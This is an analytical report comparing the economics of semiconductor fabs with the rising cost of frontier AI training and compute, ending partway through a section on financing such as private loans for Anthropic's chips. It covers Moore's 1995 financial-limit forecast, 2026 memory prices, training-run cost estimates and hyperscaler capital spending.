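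China's SMIC has older fabs, a large home market and state investors. In 2023, Huawei released a phone with a 7 nm processor that SMIC had made without EUV. WikiChip also lists SMIC at 5 nm, although the OECD describes EUV as a requirement at that node. These claims can both be true in a sense, because multi-patterning can replace EUV, but it requires more tools and lowers yields. SMIC can advance without being competitive because its protected customers and state backing let it accept costs that would ruin a foundry competing with TSMC.

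Other Chinese projects had money but lacked the expertise and suppliers. Albrecht and colleagues cite an estimate that about a dozen fab projects backed by provincial governments and investors used up $50–100 billion and collapsed without earning any revenue. That money would have paid for two and a half to five leading-edge fabs at $20 billion each.

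## Gordon Moore's 1995 forecast of a financial limit, and what happened

In 1995, Moore predicted that money would soon determine how fast chips improved. Fab costs were rising much faster than the industry's sales, and sales could not keep outgrowing the world economy. Sales growth did slow, and sales stayed at around half a percent of gross world product for about 25 years, passing 1% only in 2026. But the financial pressure Moore expected never stopped the industry as a whole, mainly because fab costs also began to rise more slowly.

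### Moore's argument

Moore noted that tools and plants were getting exponentially more expensive, and that capital costs were rising "far faster than revenue". Chipmakers had absorbed earlier increases by improving yields and keeping their equipment busier, but he thought there was little left to gain from either. A fab that raises its yield from 30% to 60% can sell twice as many chips for the same outlay, but one already at 90% can gain at most another 11%.

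The industry could still have kept up if its sales had grown faster. To show why this was unlikely, Moore compared chip sales with gross world product. They were about 0.1% of it in 1986. On the same trend they would reach 1% by about 2005, 10% by about 2025 and the whole of it by the middle of the century. If chip sales grow at a rate g and world output at a rate w, the share after t years is

S(t) = S(0) × ((1 + g)/(1 + w))^t

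If chip sales as a share of world output rise tenfold every 20 years, then (1 + g)/(1 + w) is about 1.12, where g is the annual growth rate of chip sales and w is that of world output. If world output grows 6% a year in dollars, chip sales have to grow about 19% a year, close to the 20% that Moore later gave for the industry's past growth.

That had to end at some point, and Moore expected it to end early. He said a share "much over one percent" would surprise him, because even large industries such as cars had never come near 1%. His figure for cars looks too low. Carmakers sold roughly 50 million vehicles in 1995, and at only $10,000 each that would be $500 billion, or 1.6% of world output. He may have been thinking of value added (a company's sales minus what it buys from other companies), which is what gross world product measures. But his figures for chips appear to be total sales, so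 1% was at best a rule of thumb.

If costs kept rising exponentially while revenue growth slowed, the industry could not afford each new generation on time. Moore concluded that the "rate of technological progress is going to be controlled from financial realities", and thought this at least as big a problem as the technical challenge of making features a tenth of a micron wide. He predicted slower progress and asked the engineers in his audience to make new technology affordable as well as functional. His argument treats the industry as a single buyer of fabs, so it doesn't cover the case where the same revenue has to support fewer companies.

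### Chip sales and world output since 1986

World Semiconductor Trade Statistics (WSTS), a non-profit organisation of chip companies, collects the industry's sales figures. An early total for 2025 was $791.7 billion, according to SIA's *Global Annual Semiconductor Sales Increase 25.6% to $791.7 Billion in 2025* (2026). WSTS later revised it to $795.6 billion. On 1 December 2026, it forecast sales of $1,803 billion for 2026 and $2,599 billion for 2027, as EconoTimes' *WSTS Sees Global Semiconductor Sales Near $2.6 Trillion in 2027* (2026) and IT之家's *WSTS预测：2026年全球半导体市场规模达1.8万亿美元，2027年冲击2.6万亿美元* (2026) report.

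The table compares these sales with world output at market exchange rates. The output figures from 2025 on come from the April edition of the IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026). Figures for 2015 and earlier are rounded. The last column shows Moore's trend, interpolated between the dates he gave.

| Year | Chip sales | Gross world product | Share | Share on Moore's trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
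| 1986 | $26 billion | $15 trillion | 0.17% | 0.1% |
| 1995 | $144 billion | $31 trillion | 0.46% | 0.3% |
| 2005 | $228 billion | $48 trillion | 0.48% | 1% |
| 2015 | $335 billion | $75 trillion | 0.45% | 3% |
| 2025 | $796 billion | $118 trillion | 0.67% | 10% |
| 2026 (forecast) | $1,803 billion | $126 trillion | 1.43% | 11% |
| 2027 (forecast) | $2,599 billion | $132 trillion | 1.97% | 13% |

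Moore gave his talk at the end of a boom. Chip sales had grown about 21% a year since 1986, and in 1995 they were above his trend line. The next year they fell by about 9%, as memory prices collapsed. From 1995 to 2015 they grew 4.3% a year, slightly slower than world output. If sales had reached 10% of world output in 2025, they would have been $11.8 trillion, about fifteen times the actual figure.

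So Moore was right that growth had to slow, but it slowed sooner than he expected, when chip sales were less than half of his 1% of world output. The share passed 1% in the second quarter of 2026. Sales in the first half of the year were $702 billion, according to EconoTimes' *AI Memory Demand Lifts 2026 Global Semiconductor Sales Outlook to $1.8 Trillion* (2026). Chen (2026), in *Global chip sales top US$500 billion in a single quarter*, reports $517.7 billion for the third quarter, 24.1% more than in the second. That puts the first quarter at about $285 billion and the second at about $417 billion, or 0.9% and 1.3% of world output at annual rates.

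The result depends on how we measure world output. Purchasing power parity adjusts for lower prices in poorer countries, which makes the world economy look much larger. The IMF puts world output at $223 trillion in 2026 on that basis, and chip sales would be 0.8% of it. They would pass 1% in 2027 if the WSTS forecast is right. Market exchange rates are the better choice because companies trade chips and chipmaking tools across borders at those rates.

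### Why slow sales did not slow the chipmakers

From 2001 to 2022, a new process generation arrived about every two years, compared with about every three for most of the industry's earlier history. If Moore's whole argument had been right, the slow sales of those two decades should have delayed new generations.

The main reason is that his cost forecast was wrong. After 1995 the price of a fab took about 15 years to double, much longer than the earlier trend implied. The next table shows how many new fabs the industry could buy each year if it spent 20% of its sales on them, roughly its average ratio of capital spending to sales around 2012. The last column assumes that fab prices had followed Rock's law from Moore's figure of $2 billion.

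| Year | Chip sales | Actual price of a fab | Fabs a year, actual price | Fabs a year under Rock's law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | $144 billion | $2 billion | 14 | 14 |
| 2010 | $298 billion | $4 billion | 15 | 2 |
| 2025 | $796 billion | $22.6 billion | 7 | less than one every two years |
| 2026 (forecast) | $1,803 billion | $22.6 billion | 16 | less than one |

At actual prices, the industry could afford as many fabs in 2010 as in 1995. By 2025, after prices had been rising faster for some time, it could afford only half as many, but that was still more than enough for three companies to stay at the leading edge. If Rock's law had held, a fab would have cost about $360 billion in 2025, more than the whole industry could have saved in two years. Moore's logic was sound, but he relied on a cost trend that was about to end.

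Having fewer manufacturers also helped the industry pay for new chip generations with almost no growth in revenue relative to the world economy. If keeping up with the leading edge takes $6 billion a year in process research, TSMC's recent average, 25 companies working separately would spend $150 billion, or 19% of the industry's 2025 sales. Three would spend $18 billion, or about 2%. The actual saving was smaller because some of the 25 shared their research.

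Financial limits may still have slowed progress less visibly. Recent chip generations have added fewer transistors than Moore's 0.7 rule implies, and chipmakers might have done better with unlimited money. The effect of limited money is hard to separate from the physical difficulty of making smaller transistors, since greater difficulty usually raises costs.

By 2026, the first step in Moore's argument, that capital costs rise faster than revenue, no longer described the industry either. SEMI (2026), the trade association for chip equipment makers, put sales of chipmaking equipment at $135 billion in 2025, up 15%, while chip sales rose 26%. In July, SEMI (2026) forecast that equipment sales would rise 23% to $166 billion in 2026. That would be 9% of chip sales, down from 17% in 2025.

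### How much of the 2026 jump is memory prices

Most of the increase in 2026 comes from memory chips. The table combines WSTS's December forecast with the 2025 results that its Japanese council (WSTS日本協議会) published in *WSTS 2026年春季半導体市場予測について* (2026).

| | 2025 sales | 2026 forecast | Increase | Share of world output, 2025 | Share of world output, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | $230 billion | $1,023 billion | $793 billion | 0.19% | 0.81% |
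| All other chips | $566 billion | $780 billion | $214 billion | 0.48% | 0.62% |
| Total | $796 billion | $1,803 billion | $1,008 billion | 0.67% | 1.43% |

Memory accounts for 79% of the increase. Other chips grew 38%, which would be a very good year at any other time, but that growth alone would not have taken the total past 1%.

Memory makers cannot have produced 4.4 times as many chips in a year, because new fabs take two to three years to build, so most of the extra revenue must come from higher prices. In April, the research firm Gartner (2026) forecast that DRAM prices would rise 125% in 2026. If all memory prices rose that much, they would account for about $570 billion of the year's increase in revenue. That estimate is probably too low, because the volume of memory sold would still have had to double. If volume instead rose by 25%, the average price more than tripled, and higher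 prices account for about $740 billion.

At 2025 memory prices, total chip sales in 2026 would be between 0.85% and 0.98% of world output, so the industry passed Moore's 1% only because memory prices rose. Some of the price rise reflects a better product. AI processors need high-bandwidth memory, which moves data much faster than ordinary DRAM and costs more, so the average price can go up even if no individual chip becomes more expensive.

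The forecast for 2026 is fairly safe. Sales were $1,220 billion in the first nine months, so they need to reach about $584 billion in the last quarter, 13% more than in the third. For 2027, WSTS expects memory sales above $1.5 trillion and a 49% rise in logic chip sales to nearly $700 billion. Total quarterly sales in 2027 would have to average only 11% more than in the last quarter of 2026, so the forecast mostly requires prices to stay high.

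WSTS has little information on that question. Antitrust law forbids the chip companies at its forecast meetings from discussing future prices or the balance of supply and demand, WSTS日本協議会 explains, and the spring forecast assumed that the recent surge would continue. Its forecasts over the past year have also been inaccurate. WSTS's *Global Semiconductor Market Approaches USD 1 Trillion in 2026* (2025) forecast a market about half the size the organisation now expects for that year. By June WSTS had raised the figure to $1.51 trillion, with growth "overwhelmingly driven" by memory, according to its *Global Semiconductor Market Surges Beyond $1.5T 2026* (2026), and in December it added another $290 billion. Those errors were all underestimates, but a method that assumes recent conditions will last can miss a fall just as badly.

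Prices could start to fall within a few years. In *Memory shortage to ease in 2027 before chip growth hits 2029 wall*, Chiang (2026) reports that the Beijing consultancy Sigmaintell expects new DRAM capacity to narrow the shortage significantly in 2027. It forecasts that chip sales will grow through 2028 and may pull back in 2029. SEMI expects spending on DRAM equipment to rise 39% in 2026 and reach $56.9 billion in 2028, about twice its 2025 level.

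Memory makers are nevertheless investing cautiously relative to their sales, which have more than quadrupled. SEMI's figures imply that their equipment spending will rise about 37% this year but fall from 17% of memory sales to 5%. They may doubt that prices will stay high, or they may lack the cleanroom space for more tools.

Memory sales fell 40% between 2021 and 2023. Suppose they fall 40% again by 2029, from $1.5 trillion to $0.9 trillion, while sales of other chips stay at their forecast 2027 level of about $1.1 trillion. Total chip sales would then be about $2 trillion, which is still 1.4% of the roughly $145 trillion the IMF projects for world output. Memory sales would have to fall about 80% to bring the share just below 1%.

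That may be too reassuring, because memory and logic now depend on the same customers. In August, Gartner (2026) estimated that AI data centres account for 36.5% of chip revenue in 2026 and will exceed 53% by 2030. If AI companies cut their spending, logic sales would fall along with memory sales. If logic sales returned to their 2025 level on top of the 40% fall in memory, the share would be about 1.1%. Chip sales will probably lose much of their recent gain, but they may well settle above 1%.

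Moore didn't foresee this kind of demand. He expected the information industry to become the largest in the world but assumed the chips inside its products would remain a small part of the world economy. The surge also came three decades after his talk, so it can't explain how chipmakers paid for the generations in between.

### Other forecasts of an economic end

Others expected economics to limit progress both before and after Moore. Robert Noyce warned in 1977 that economics would probably stop miniaturisation before physics did, but he gave no date. Chipmakers have kept shrinking transistors for almost five decades since.

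In the mid-1990s, Dan Hutcheson forecast that transistors would stop getting cheaper between 2003 and 2005. Bajarin's cost model puts the first clear rise in cost per transistor at N2, about twenty years after that window, although costs may have stopped falling somewhat earlier.

When Hutcheson declared the cost side of Moore's law dead in October 2025, he had much better evidence than the forecasters of the 1990s. Even so, chip sales more than doubled the next year, and chipmakers spent more on tools. Those forecasters assumed that customers bought new chips mainly because each transistor cost less, but AI companies have been willing to pay more per transistor for speed and lower power use.

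By September 1997, two and a half years after his talk, Moore had changed his mind. He saw no shortage of capital that would impose a limit, even though chip sales were still below their 1995 level and memory prices had just crashed.

These forecasts went wrong in similar ways. The forecasters asked whether existing companies, with their existing customers, could keep paying rising costs. Larger wafers then made each fab more productive, foundries combined the orders of many companies, and new products brought in customers who valued chips more. None of these changes was certain, and a forecaster who counted on all three in 1995 would have seemed reckless.

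### Where a ceiling has stopped anyone

Individual companies have reached their spending limits many times. GlobalFoundries and IBM both gave up leading-edge manufacturing when they could no longer justify the cost of the next generation of chips. Their decisions did not delay the next generation, because other manufacturers took over the orders.

The size of the world economy has never constrained the chip industry. The whole industry is expected to spend $166 billion on equipment in 2026, which is 0.13% of world output. Even under the forecast for 2027, customers would spend only about 2% of world output on chips, though that is a large share for one industry.

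The limit for the industry as a whole is harder to estimate because it depends on what customers will pay, which changed by a factor of more than two within a year in 2026. A shortage of money has not yet stopped the industry from reaching a new generation. The kind of squeeze Moore described could still come if chipmakers built for today's prices and demand then fell. SEMI forecasts equipment sales of $229 billion in 2028. Equipment spending equaled 17% of chip sales in 2025, and keeping it at that share in 2028 would require about $1.35 trillion in chip sales. If chip sales instead fell to their 2025 level, equipment spending would equal 29% of them, not including the cost of buildings.

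## What it costs to stay at the frontier of AI training

The largest AI training run with a public cost estimate probably cost between $0.5 billion and $1.8 billion in computing, less than a tenth of the price of a leading-edge fab. But the companies that train the most capable models spend far more to keep up. OpenAI plans to spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, not far below TSMC's capital spending budget of $60 billion to $64 billion. Computing budgets at OpenAI and Anthropic have been tripling or quadrupling every year, while the price of a fab takes eight years to quadruple under Rock's law.

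### Estimating the cost of one run

A training run is the computation that sets a model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds. Thousands of AI chips work on it together for weeks or months, so

cost = chips × hours × cost per chip-hour

Developers often keep the number of chips and hours to themselves. Researchers can instead start from the total amount of arithmetic, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. If utilisation is the share of a chip's top speed that it reaches in practice, then

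chip-hours = total FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600)

The largest known run produced Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI. It took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks spending and computing in AI. Nvidia's H100 chip has a peak speed of 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second. At 40% utilisation, the run needs

5 × 10^26 ÷ (9.89 × 10^14 × 0.4 × 3,600) = 351 million chip-hours

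The training run would keep 200,000 chips busy for 73 days. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes that renting a comparable chip costs $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. At $2 an hour, the run would cost about $700 million.

A developer that owns its chips pays for the value they lose during the run, plus electricity. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, estimate that loss from the rate at which newer chips offer more computing for the money. A chip loses about 28% of its value in its first year, which they approximate as

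hardware cost ≈ value per chip at the start × (chip-hours ÷ 8,760) × 0.32

xAI's Colossus cluster in Memphis had 200,000 chips in March 2025 and hardware worth about $7 billion, according to Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*. That is $35,000 per chip, including its share of the servers and networking. If the hardware was new, the formula gives $1.29 per chip-hour, or $450 million for the run. Electricity for a 300-megawatt site over 73 days adds about $44 million at 8.3 cents per kilowatt-hour, for a total of roughly $500 million. Spreading the $7 billion evenly over five years instead would lower the hardware cost to $280 million.

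Utilisation could change the estimated cost more than any of these choices. Chips work much less efficiently during reinforcement learning, when the model attempts tasks and learns from its successes, because they spend most of their time generating attempts. If half of the run's arithmetic were reinforcement learning at 10% utilisation, the run would need 878 million chip-hours and cost $1.8 billion at the same rent.

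A training run costs much less than the hardware it uses. Cottier and colleagues estimate that the final run for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, cost $40 million, while the hardware cost $800 million to buy. The owner could use the hardware for other work afterwards.

### From 2.4× to 3.5× a year

Cottier and colleagues applied the owner's method to 41 models released between late 2015 and the end of 2023, each among the ten that had used the most computing when it came out. The cost of the final training run had grown 2.4× a year since 2016 (90% confidence interval: 2.0× to 2.9×). Costs based on rental prices grew at almost the same rate but were about twice as high on average. Excluding models trained on Google's own chips, whose cost is harder to estimate because Google does not sell them, raised the estimated growth rate to about 3× a year.

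They also predicted that the most expensive run would cost $1 billion by the start of 2027, which now looks a little low. If Grok 4 cost $500 million in July 2025, the record cost had risen 12.5-fold in the 28 months since GPT-4, or about 3× a year. On the higher estimates, the record had already passed $1 billion.

Training costs are rising 3.5× a year, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026. Two other figures from the same dashboard imply nearly the same rate. The computing used to train frontier language models has grown 5× a year since 2020, while AI chips' performance per dollar has grown 1.49× a year since 2023. Dividing the first by the second gives cost growth of 3.4× a year. Epoch AI's range for the growth in computing is 4× to 6×, which would put cost growth between 2.7× and 4.0×.

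Researchers inferred all these figures from chip counts, computing and prices, not from company accounts. Epoch AI has had little data on closed models since early 2025, so the 3.5× figure may describe the years before 2026 better than 2026. Epoch AI or its staff also contributed to nearly all of the estimates, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears.

### Why clusters grew more slowly than runs

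Pilz and colleagues found that the hardware cost of the largest AI clusters grew more slowly, at 1.9× a year from 2019 to 2025. They attribute the gap between this and the 2.4× growth in training costs partly to longer training runs. If a developer buys a cluster for 1.9 times as much and uses it for 1.4 times as long, the run costs 2.7 times as much. Run lengths grew about 1.4× a year over this period, which accounts for slightly more than the whole gap.

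Pilz and colleagues also mention the rising cost of research staff, but this cannot explain the difference, because the 2.4× covers only hardware and energy for the final run. However, researchers and engineers accounted for 29% to 49% of the full development cost, including their equity, for four models that Cottier and colleagues studied in more detail, one of which was GPT-4.

The sample of clusters probably matters too. Pilz and colleagues included government supercomputers, whose performance grew only 1.9× a year, compared with 2.7× for company-owned ones. Cottier and colleagues looked only at the hardware behind frontier models and found that its purchase price grew 2.5× a year.

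Costs may also have grown faster since then. The largest known AI data centre, Colossus 2, now has the computing power of 1.5 million H100 chips, about 7.5 times that of Colossus in March 2025. If chip performance per dollar kept improving by 1.49× a year, its hardware would cost about $27 billion. If the cost of the largest cluster had kept growing by 1.9× a year, it would have reached only about $20 billion by now.

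Longer training runs will soon be unable to make up the difference. A 73-day run that lengthened by 1.4× a year would take a full year by 2030, and its chips would be out of date before the model was finished. Once runs stop getting longer, cluster costs have to rise as fast as training costs.

### What corresponds to a fab

The cost of the final training run, the figure people usually quote, is a poor comparison for the cost of a fab. The run produces no lasting facility and uses a data centre for only a few months. The figure also excludes most of the computing a developer needs to work out what to train.

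Denain and Wu compared the cost of final training runs with all spending on research computing at OpenAI and two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. A large part of the spending went instead to experiments, to generating training data, and to models the companies never released.

| Company and period | Research computing | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | about $5 billion | 9.6% |
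| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax, late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |

MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed their research computing when they sold shares in Hong Kong. Denain and Wu estimated the cost of the two companies' final runs with the FLOP formula above. Both of OpenAI's numbers are estimates. The share for MiniMax is especially uncertain because about 40% of its training cost comes from one video model that may have cost between $5 million and $51 million.

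Even so, final runs accounted for less than a quarter of spending at all three companies. Cottier and colleagues assumed in 2024 that developing a model takes 1.2 to 4 times the computing of its final run. OpenAI's total was about ten times what it spent on final runs, though that total includes research for later models and is measured in dollars rather than computing. Experiments tend to leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so the ratio in computing is probably lower.

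If exploration is the main expense, a company that copies what already works should skip much of it and spend a larger share on final runs. MiniMax fits that pattern but Z.ai doesn't, and Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to tell whether the pattern holds.

The data centre is physically the closest match to a fab. Like a fab, it is a building full of expensive machines that go out of date quickly, and it takes about two years to build. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimated that a typical data centre with a gigawatt of computing equipment costs $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to operate. The up-front cost is nearly twice the price of a $20 billion fab. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers hub* estimates $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, of which $30 billion, or 68%, goes on computing hardware. Production tools take a similar share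 of the cost of a fab.

Both figures are modeled estimates for a typical site, not prices that anyone paid. The yearly cost depends mostly on how long the chips stay useful. Epoch AI converts the purchase price into equal yearly payments that include the return investors expect. With operating costs added, the total is about $8.5 billion a year. It would be $13 billion if the hardware lasted only three years and $7 billion if it lasted seven. Electricity, maintenance and all other running costs make up only about a tenth of the $8.5 billion.

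But a company can stay at the frontier without owning a data centre, much as a fabless company can sell advanced chips without a fab. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent most of it from cloud providers such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. A company can also own a huge data centre and use little of it for its own models. xAI, now part of SpaceX, agreed in 2026 to rent all of its Colossus 1 data centre to Anthropic.

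A developer's yearly spending on computing for research and training is the best counterpart to the cost of a fab when asking who can afford to keep up. It corresponds to what a chipmaker spends each year on new fabs and process research. The figure should exclude computing for inference (running finished models for customers) because that spending rises and falls with sales.

The leaders choose these budgets, which may be larger than a company needs to keep up. In Sutton's theory, however, rivals have to respond to that spending.

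### The budgets of OpenAI and Anthropic

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026. That is about three times the roughly $16 billion that the press reported for 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The 2026 figure is a plan, so actual spending may differ.

OpenAI is also the only frontier developer to have disclosed its computing capacity over time. The data centres it uses drew 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. At $38 billion per gigawatt, building 1.9 gigawatts of capacity would cost about $72 billion, more than four times what OpenAI reportedly paid for computing in 2025. Because OpenAI rents capacity, others bear most of the up-front cost.

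About half of OpenAI's computing in 2025 went to research and training, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). That implies spending of about $8 billion, up from an estimated $5 billion in 2024. If the share is still half in 2026, that spending will be $25 billion. By comparison, a chipmaker that builds one fab per process generation needs about $14 billion a year for fabs and research.

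Anthropic's figures are firmer, because the company has published accounts for a planned share sale. It spent $8.9 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, up from $2.3 billion a year earlier (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense*, 2026). *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) gives $5.6 billion for the second quarter alone. Epoch AI reported in November that spending was nearly $10 billion in the third quarter, or close to $40 billion at a yearly rate. Spending in all of 2023 was $433 million.

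| Company and period | Spending on computing | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 | $16 billion | press reports |
| OpenAI, 2026 | $50 billion | plan stated by its president |
| Anthropic, first half of 2025 | $2.3 billion | company filing |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | $8.9 billion | company filing |
| Anthropic, third quarter of 2026 | nearly $10 billion | reported by Epoch AI after the company filed its results |

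Some of Anthropic's increase reflects higher prices. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that $5.0 billion of the third-quarter total went on short-term contracts, which the company said cost "significantly more" than its multi-year ones. The size of the premium isn't public, but if it were 50%, the same computing on long contracts would have cost about $3.3 billion, and the quarter's bill would have been a little over $8 billion. Computing rents had already risen about 30% in 2026 by May, so a developer's spending grows faster than the amount of computing it buys.

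Anthropic is now trying to lock in cheaper capacity. It has signed commitments worth about $895 billion, most of them for computing and infrastructure (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). The payments are spread over many years, so the total should not be compared with a yearly budget or the price of one fab. They include $125 billion in rent over five years for data centres that partners will build and run for Anthropic alone. This brings the company closer to being like a chipmaker with its own fab, because it will owe the rent whether or not it has enough work for the chips.

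Google's and Meta's spending on frontier AI is harder to estimate because they own most of their AI chips and also use them for advertising, recommendations and, in Google's case, cloud customers. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, had the equivalent of 1.6 million H100 chips, with a range of 1.0 to 2.5 million. By the same estimates, OpenAI had 1.7 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's AI laboratory 1.0 million and xAI 0.6 million. Google and Meta may therefore spend as much on frontier AI as Anthropic or OpenAI, but outsiders cannot determine the amount from their accounts.

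### The pace compared with Rock's law

The table compares doubling times and shows how long each cost would take to rise 5,000-fold, which took fabs more than fifty years.

| Cost | Growth a year | Doubling time | Time to rise 5,000-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fab, Rock's law | 1.19× | 4 years | 49 years |
| Fab, actual since 1970 | 1.17× | 4.5 years | 55 years |
| Largest AI clusters, hardware, 2019–2025 | 1.9× | 13 months | 13 years |
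| OpenAI's research computing, 2024–2026 | 2.2× | 10 months | 11 years |
| Final run, Cottier and colleagues | 2.4× | 9.5 months | 10 years |
| OpenAI's total computing | 3× | 7.6 months | 8 years |
| Final run, Epoch AI in 2026 | 3.5× | 6.6 months | 7 years |
| Anthropic's total computing | 4× | 6 months | 6 years |

Even the slowest-growing AI measure doubles more than three times as fast as the cost of a chip fab does under Rock's law. The row for OpenAI's research computing is the most relevant to the cost of keeping up, but it is also one of the least certain because it relies on an estimate for 2024 and an assumed share of a plan for 2026.

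AI developers also rely more on spending, and less on cheaper technology, than chipmakers did. If both Moore's law and Rock's law hold, the cost of a fab doubles while the number of transistors per chip quadruples. When the computing used for training quadruples at Epoch AI's current rates, the cost of the run rises almost threefold. Better chips have supplied only about a quarter of the growth in training computing, measured on a logarithmic scale, and larger budgets have supplied the rest. (This is the cost of reaching the frontier. The cost of matching an older model falls quickly.)

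The history of fab costs is a reason not to extrapolate these trends far. Fab costs grew much more slowly after 1995, and most of the AI data series cover less than a decade.

OpenAI and Anthropic have also been growing faster than the world's supply of AI computing, which no company can do forever. Together they probably used 15% to 20% of that supply at the end of 2025. OpenAI quadrupled its computing power that year, while the world total tripled. If both companies kept outgrowing the total at that rate, starting from a combined 20% share, they would use about 80% of it within five years. After that they could grow only as fast as the whole industry builds data centres.

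The trends for runs and clusters also soon conflict. At 3.5× a year from GPT-4's $40 million, a final run would cost $200 billion by the start of 2030. At 1.9× a year from Colossus, the hardware in the largest cluster would cost about $155 billion by then, and it would lose about $50 billion in value over a year of full use. The run would therefore need four such clusters for a full year. Training costs can keep rising 3.5× a year only if developers build clusters much faster than they did up to 2025, or spread each run over several of them.

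## Who pays for frontier compute and where the money could run out

Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Google's parent Alphabet expect to spend $720 billion to $740 billion on capex in 2026, most of it on data centres. That takes nearly all the cash their businesses bring in, so they and the AI developers that rent from them are turning to bonds, private loans, leases and new shares. Lenders now charge the weakest borrowers much more, while the strongest companies can still raise record sums. But spending can't keep growing at the present pace for long, because at 70% a year it would reach 3% of gross world product around the middle of 2029.

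### The size of the bill

Amazon expects capital spending of about $220 billion in 2026, Alphabet $195 billion to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta $135 billion to $145 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Four Tech Giants Forecast Up to $740 Billion in 2026 Capital Spending* (2026). Microsoft cut its forecast by $5 billion in October, which *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) attributes to late deliveries of capacity from other companies, not to a shortage of money.

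Forecasts for a wider group have risen quickly. In May, TrendForce's *North American AI Data Center Expansion Drives 2026 CapEx* (2026) put the year's capex for nine American and Chinese cloud companies at $830 billion. Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027* reports that TrendForce has since raised that forecast to $957 billion, about double the 2025 total, and expects more than $1.5 trillion in 2027. S&P Global Ratings' *AI Infrastructure Investment To Exceed $1.3 Trillion By 2027* (2026) covers six companies. 金融界's *杰富瑞：四大科技巨头2027年资本开支一致预期达1.04万亿美元* (2026) puts stock analysts' average forecast for the four largest at $1.04 trillion in 2027.

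| Companies | 2026 | 2027 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft | $720–740 billion | $1.04 trillion | Fitzgerald; 金融界 |
| Those four, Oracle and SpaceX | not stated | over $1.3 trillion | S&P Global Ratings |
| Nine cloud companies | $957 billion | over $1.5 trillion | Telecompaper |

The 2027 figure of $1.04 trillion for the four largest looks cautious. They spent over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, a yearly rate of $840 billion, and the 2027 figure is only 24% above that. Analysts have also forecast far too low before, raising their average forecast for 2026 from roughly $485 billion in January to about $730 billion in July (The Next Web, 2026).

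None of these totals measures AI spending exactly. Amazon's includes warehouses, and all of them leave out smaller data-centre companies. But Epoch AI puts total AI capex in 2026 at close to $1 trillion a year, so TrendForce's $957 billion is a reasonable approximation. That figure already includes chip sales, because the price of a server covers its processors and memory, so adding chip sales to it would count them twice.

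### When capex overtakes cash flow

Operating cash flow is the cash a business brings in before it invests, and free cash flow is what remains after capex. In June, Epoch AI fitted trends to the accounts of the four largest companies and Oracle from the second quarter of 2023 to the first quarter of 2026. Capex was growing about 70% a year and operating cash flow only about 23%. At those rates, capex would overtake operating cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. Starting the cash-flow trend at a different date moves the crossing about one quarter earlier or later.

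The third-quarter results fit this forecast. Fitzgerald reports that Amazon, Alphabet and Meta all had negative free cash flow. Epoch AI's trends implied that Alphabet would not reach that point until early 2027, and Meta not until around the third quarter of that year. Alphabet's $9.1 billion shortfall was partly due to timing, because it paid a European fine and bought inventory for sales of its own AI chips.

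The four largest companies' combined free cash flow over the previous twelve months fell from $150.6 billion to $62.4 billion in the third quarter of 2026. The new total includes that quarter and drops the third quarter of 2025, so quarterly free cash flow was about $88 billion lower than a year earlier. The companies averaged $52 billion a quarter in the year to September 2025. If the third quarter of 2025 was typical of that year, their combined free cash flow in the third quarter of 2026 was about minus $36 billion.

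A company with negative free cash flow can still report a profit because depreciation spreads the cost of equipment over several years. Alphabet, for example, uses six years for its servers. The Decoder notes that all five companies in Epoch AI's analysis were still profitable in June. Such companies can keep spending as long as someone covers the cash shortfall. S&P Global Ratings expects negative free cash flow at all six hyperscalers in 2026 and 2027, with no recovery until 2029. Even that recovery assumes that revenue growth speeds up and capex growth slows from 2028.

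### Bonds, private loans and leases

Large companies usually turn first to bonds, which are loans that investors can trade. By early June 2026, the four largest companies and Oracle had raised $255 billion that year from bonds and new shares, more than twice the total for all of 2025, according to Axios' *Wall Street is raining unprecedented cash on the hyperscalers* (2026). Alphabet raised $85 billion by selling shares. If the $255 billion includes that sale, bonds supplied at most $170 billion of it.

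AI developers find it harder to borrow in this way because they have shorter records and less reliable income. Some rely on private credit, which is lending by investment funds and insurers outside the public bond market. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces one such loan of $34.5 billion, which pays for more than a gigawatt of Google's TPU chips for Anthropic.

Funds led by the investment firm Apollo lend to a special purpose vehicle, a company set up for this one deal, rather than to Anthropic itself. That company buys the racks of chips, leases them to Anthropic for five years, and repays the lenders from Anthropic's payments. Broadcom, which supplies the chips, has promised to cover part of the losses if Anthropic stops paying. The lenders release the money in about 16 stages as racks arrive, so they never lend much before the equipment that secures the debt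 is delivered.

| Part of the loan | Amount | Interest rate | Does Broadcom cover losses? |
|---|---|---|---|
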